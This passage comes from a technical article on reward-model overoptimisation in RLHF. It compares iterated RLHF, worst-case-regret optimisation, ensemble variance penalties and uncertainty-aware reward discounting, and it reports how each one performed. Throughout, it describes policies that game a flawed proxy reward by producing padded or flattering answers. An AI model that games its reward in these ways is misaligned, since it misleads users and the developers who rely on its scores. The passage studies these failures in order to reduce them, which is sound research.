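| Comparison data | Latest round only; all rounds; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds |
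| Reward model | Latest; average or minimum of all models' scores; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy for each round | Original; latest; a blend of earlier policies | Original |

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, if each round started from the original policy, the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergences with all three ways of combining the data. The gap between proxy and gold reward also narrowed with each round. But most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth regardless of the design choices.

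Using all the data worked best, but by the fourth round it required four times as many comparisons as in the first, so some of the benefit may have come from having more data rather than fresher data. The other two data options kept the amount constant and still did much better than the first round, which suggests that fresh comparisons help even without more data. However, the first reward model may have been unusually weak. In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

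The starting policy matters because flaws learned in one round can persist after the reward model changes. When each round began from the latest policy, training couldn't undo the damage from earlier rounds, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become so similar that training had little left to choose between. Blending the parameters of earlier policies gave steady improvement on average but failed in the runs with the worst overoptimisation. Returning to the original policy avoids these problems but also discards any useful changes from earlier training.

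Combining reward models helped more when they were larger. When each had 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or taking the lowest came close to the results from pooling all the data. But up to four reward models then have to score each of the policy's answers.

### Planning for regret instead of the worst reward

A developer who can't collect more judgements could train a policy that does reasonably well even if the score is wrong. *Distributionally robust* methods assume that the true reward is near the proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) considers every reward whose differences from the proxy add up to at most a budget $\delta$ over the possible answers to a prompt.

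The usual approach maximises the *worst-case value*, the lowest average reward that the policy could get under any of these rewards. The 2026 method instead minimises the *worst-case regret*. Regret is the gap between what the policy gets and what the best policy would have got under the same reward. If $r_i$ is the proxy score of answer $i$ and $\pi_i$ is its probability, the two quantities are

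$$\text{value} = \sum_i \pi_i r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i, \qquad \text{regret} = \delta + \max_i(r_i - \delta\pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i r_i$$

Suppose answer A scores 3, answer B scores 2, and the budget is 2.

| How often the policy gives A | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

A policy that always gives A could lose 2 points if A's score is too high. Planning for the worst-case value therefore leads to an even split, which ignores A's higher score. But an even split has high regret if A is really worth 5, because it averages 3.5 instead of 5. Giving A 75% of the time balances the regret from underestimating either answer.

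The algorithm can't list every possible answer, so it works with 16 sampled answers per prompt. It adds a bonus to high-scoring answers that the policy rarely gives, which keeps the policy from converging on one answer too quickly. The budget grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, since the score is likely to be less accurate there.

The researchers trained a policy with 500 million parameters against a smaller proxy that agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's highest gold reward relative to the starting policy, averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are common reinforcement-learning algorithms, used here without a KL penalty.

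| Method | Highest gold reward |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus for one answer only | 1.17 |
| Five reward models, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Five reward models, simple average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Planning for the worst-case value was clearly too cautious here, since it did worse than training on the raw score. The regret method's advantage over GRPO is smaller, and the simpler version did worse than GRPO. Wang and colleagues also used the stronger reward model to help choose the new method's settings. The table shows only peaks, which a developer can't see without a gold model. The methods gave similar results with a better proxy, which agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, because there was little error left to hedge against.

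When the proxy ranks all answers correctly, planning for regret provably does at least as well as planning for the worst-case value. But always giving the top-scoring answer would then do even better, so this result is not a reason to hedge.

Hedging can greatly reduce welfare when the ranking is false. In the three-answer example, padded answers score 3 but have a welfare of −3, so a budget of 6 is just enough to include the true welfare. With that budget, exactly minimizing worst-case regret produces padded answers 61% of the time, for an average welfare of −1.56. Maximizing worst-case value produces each kind of answer a third of the time, for an average of −0.67. Both averages are far below the starting policy's 0.50.

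This happens because the budget treats an error in a rare answer's score as no more likely than an error in a common one's. A KL or chi-squared penalty would keep padded answers rare because they started out rare. However, real training stops long before the exact solution. Part of the paper's theory also allows larger errors for answers that the data cover poorly, but the training algorithm uses the simpler budget.

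### Penalties for uncertain scores

A more targeted approach lowers the score only where something suggests it may be wrong. One common sign is disagreement among several reward models. The penalised method in the table above scores an answer by the average of five models' scores minus their variance. If all five models give one answer a 2, it keeps its score of 2. If they give another answer scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, its average is 3 but its variance is 2, so its final score is 1 and training favours the first answer.

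The fairest test compares the same five models with and without this penalty, which raised the peak gold reward only from 0.94 to 1.00. The comparison with the regret method is less fair because the five models were built on different, mostly smaller networks than the single proxy was.

The penalty makes a policy too cautious when good answers are unfamiliar. Reward models trained mostly on full solutions might give a tutor's hint very different scores, and training would then discourage hints even if they help students more. The penalty's strength also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the average but quadruples the variance, so in the example the first answer would score 4 and the second −2. A setting that worked for one set of reward models can therefore be much too strong for another.

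Disagreement can also be absent when it is most needed, because reward models that learned from the same raters can share the same mistakes.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives a reward less weight when models disagree or when the people rating each answer disagree, on the assumption that the reward's error grows with both kinds of disagreement. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the experiments used simulated annotators and no language models.

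People's ratings can also differ without any of them being wrong. Suppose one answer benefits a fifth of users by 5 units and does nothing for the rest, while another benefits everyone by 0.5. The first has the higher average benefit, 1 compared with 0.5. But if ratings reflect these benefits exactly, the first answer's ratings have a variance of 4, and subtracting that from the mean gives a score of −3. The second answer's ratings have no variance, so its score stays at 0.5. This penalty would steer the policy away from answers that greatly benefit a minority, even though every rating was correct.

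### Fresh judgement and user outcomes

None of these four studies measured what happened to users, so their results show only that a remedy can bring one score closer to another or improve behaviour in a simulation. If raters like flattery, importance weighting helps the reward model learn that preference more accurately for the policy's current answers, and another round of RLHF collects more ratings from people who share it. A robust budget could cover the error in principle, but Wang and colleagues base theirs on the gap between the proxy and the gold model, which doesn't reveal errors the two share.

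Evidence about outcomes is easiest to add in iterated RLHF, because training already pauses to collect new data on the latest policy. A developer could replace some of the immediate votes with questions asked a week later, or with a test of what students can do on their own. Either would take much more time. If a comparison takes five minutes, a round of 1,000 takes about 83 hours of raters' time. The Turkish mathematics trial took nearly 6,000 hours of pupils' time over four sessions and compared only three ways of practising.

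Importance weighting might keep these expensive records useful for longer. An outcome usually belongs to one answer rather than a pair, so its weight contains one probability ratio instead of two. In the example with short and long answers, 1,000 outcome records from the old policy would provide about as much information as 500 from the current one, while 1,000 pairwise votes would provide about as much as 250. Developers would still have to test new kinds of answers on users directly, because the old records contain no information about them. Disagreement among reward models could help developers choose which answers to test, although in the rent experiments, audits targeted this way were no more effective per audit than random ones.
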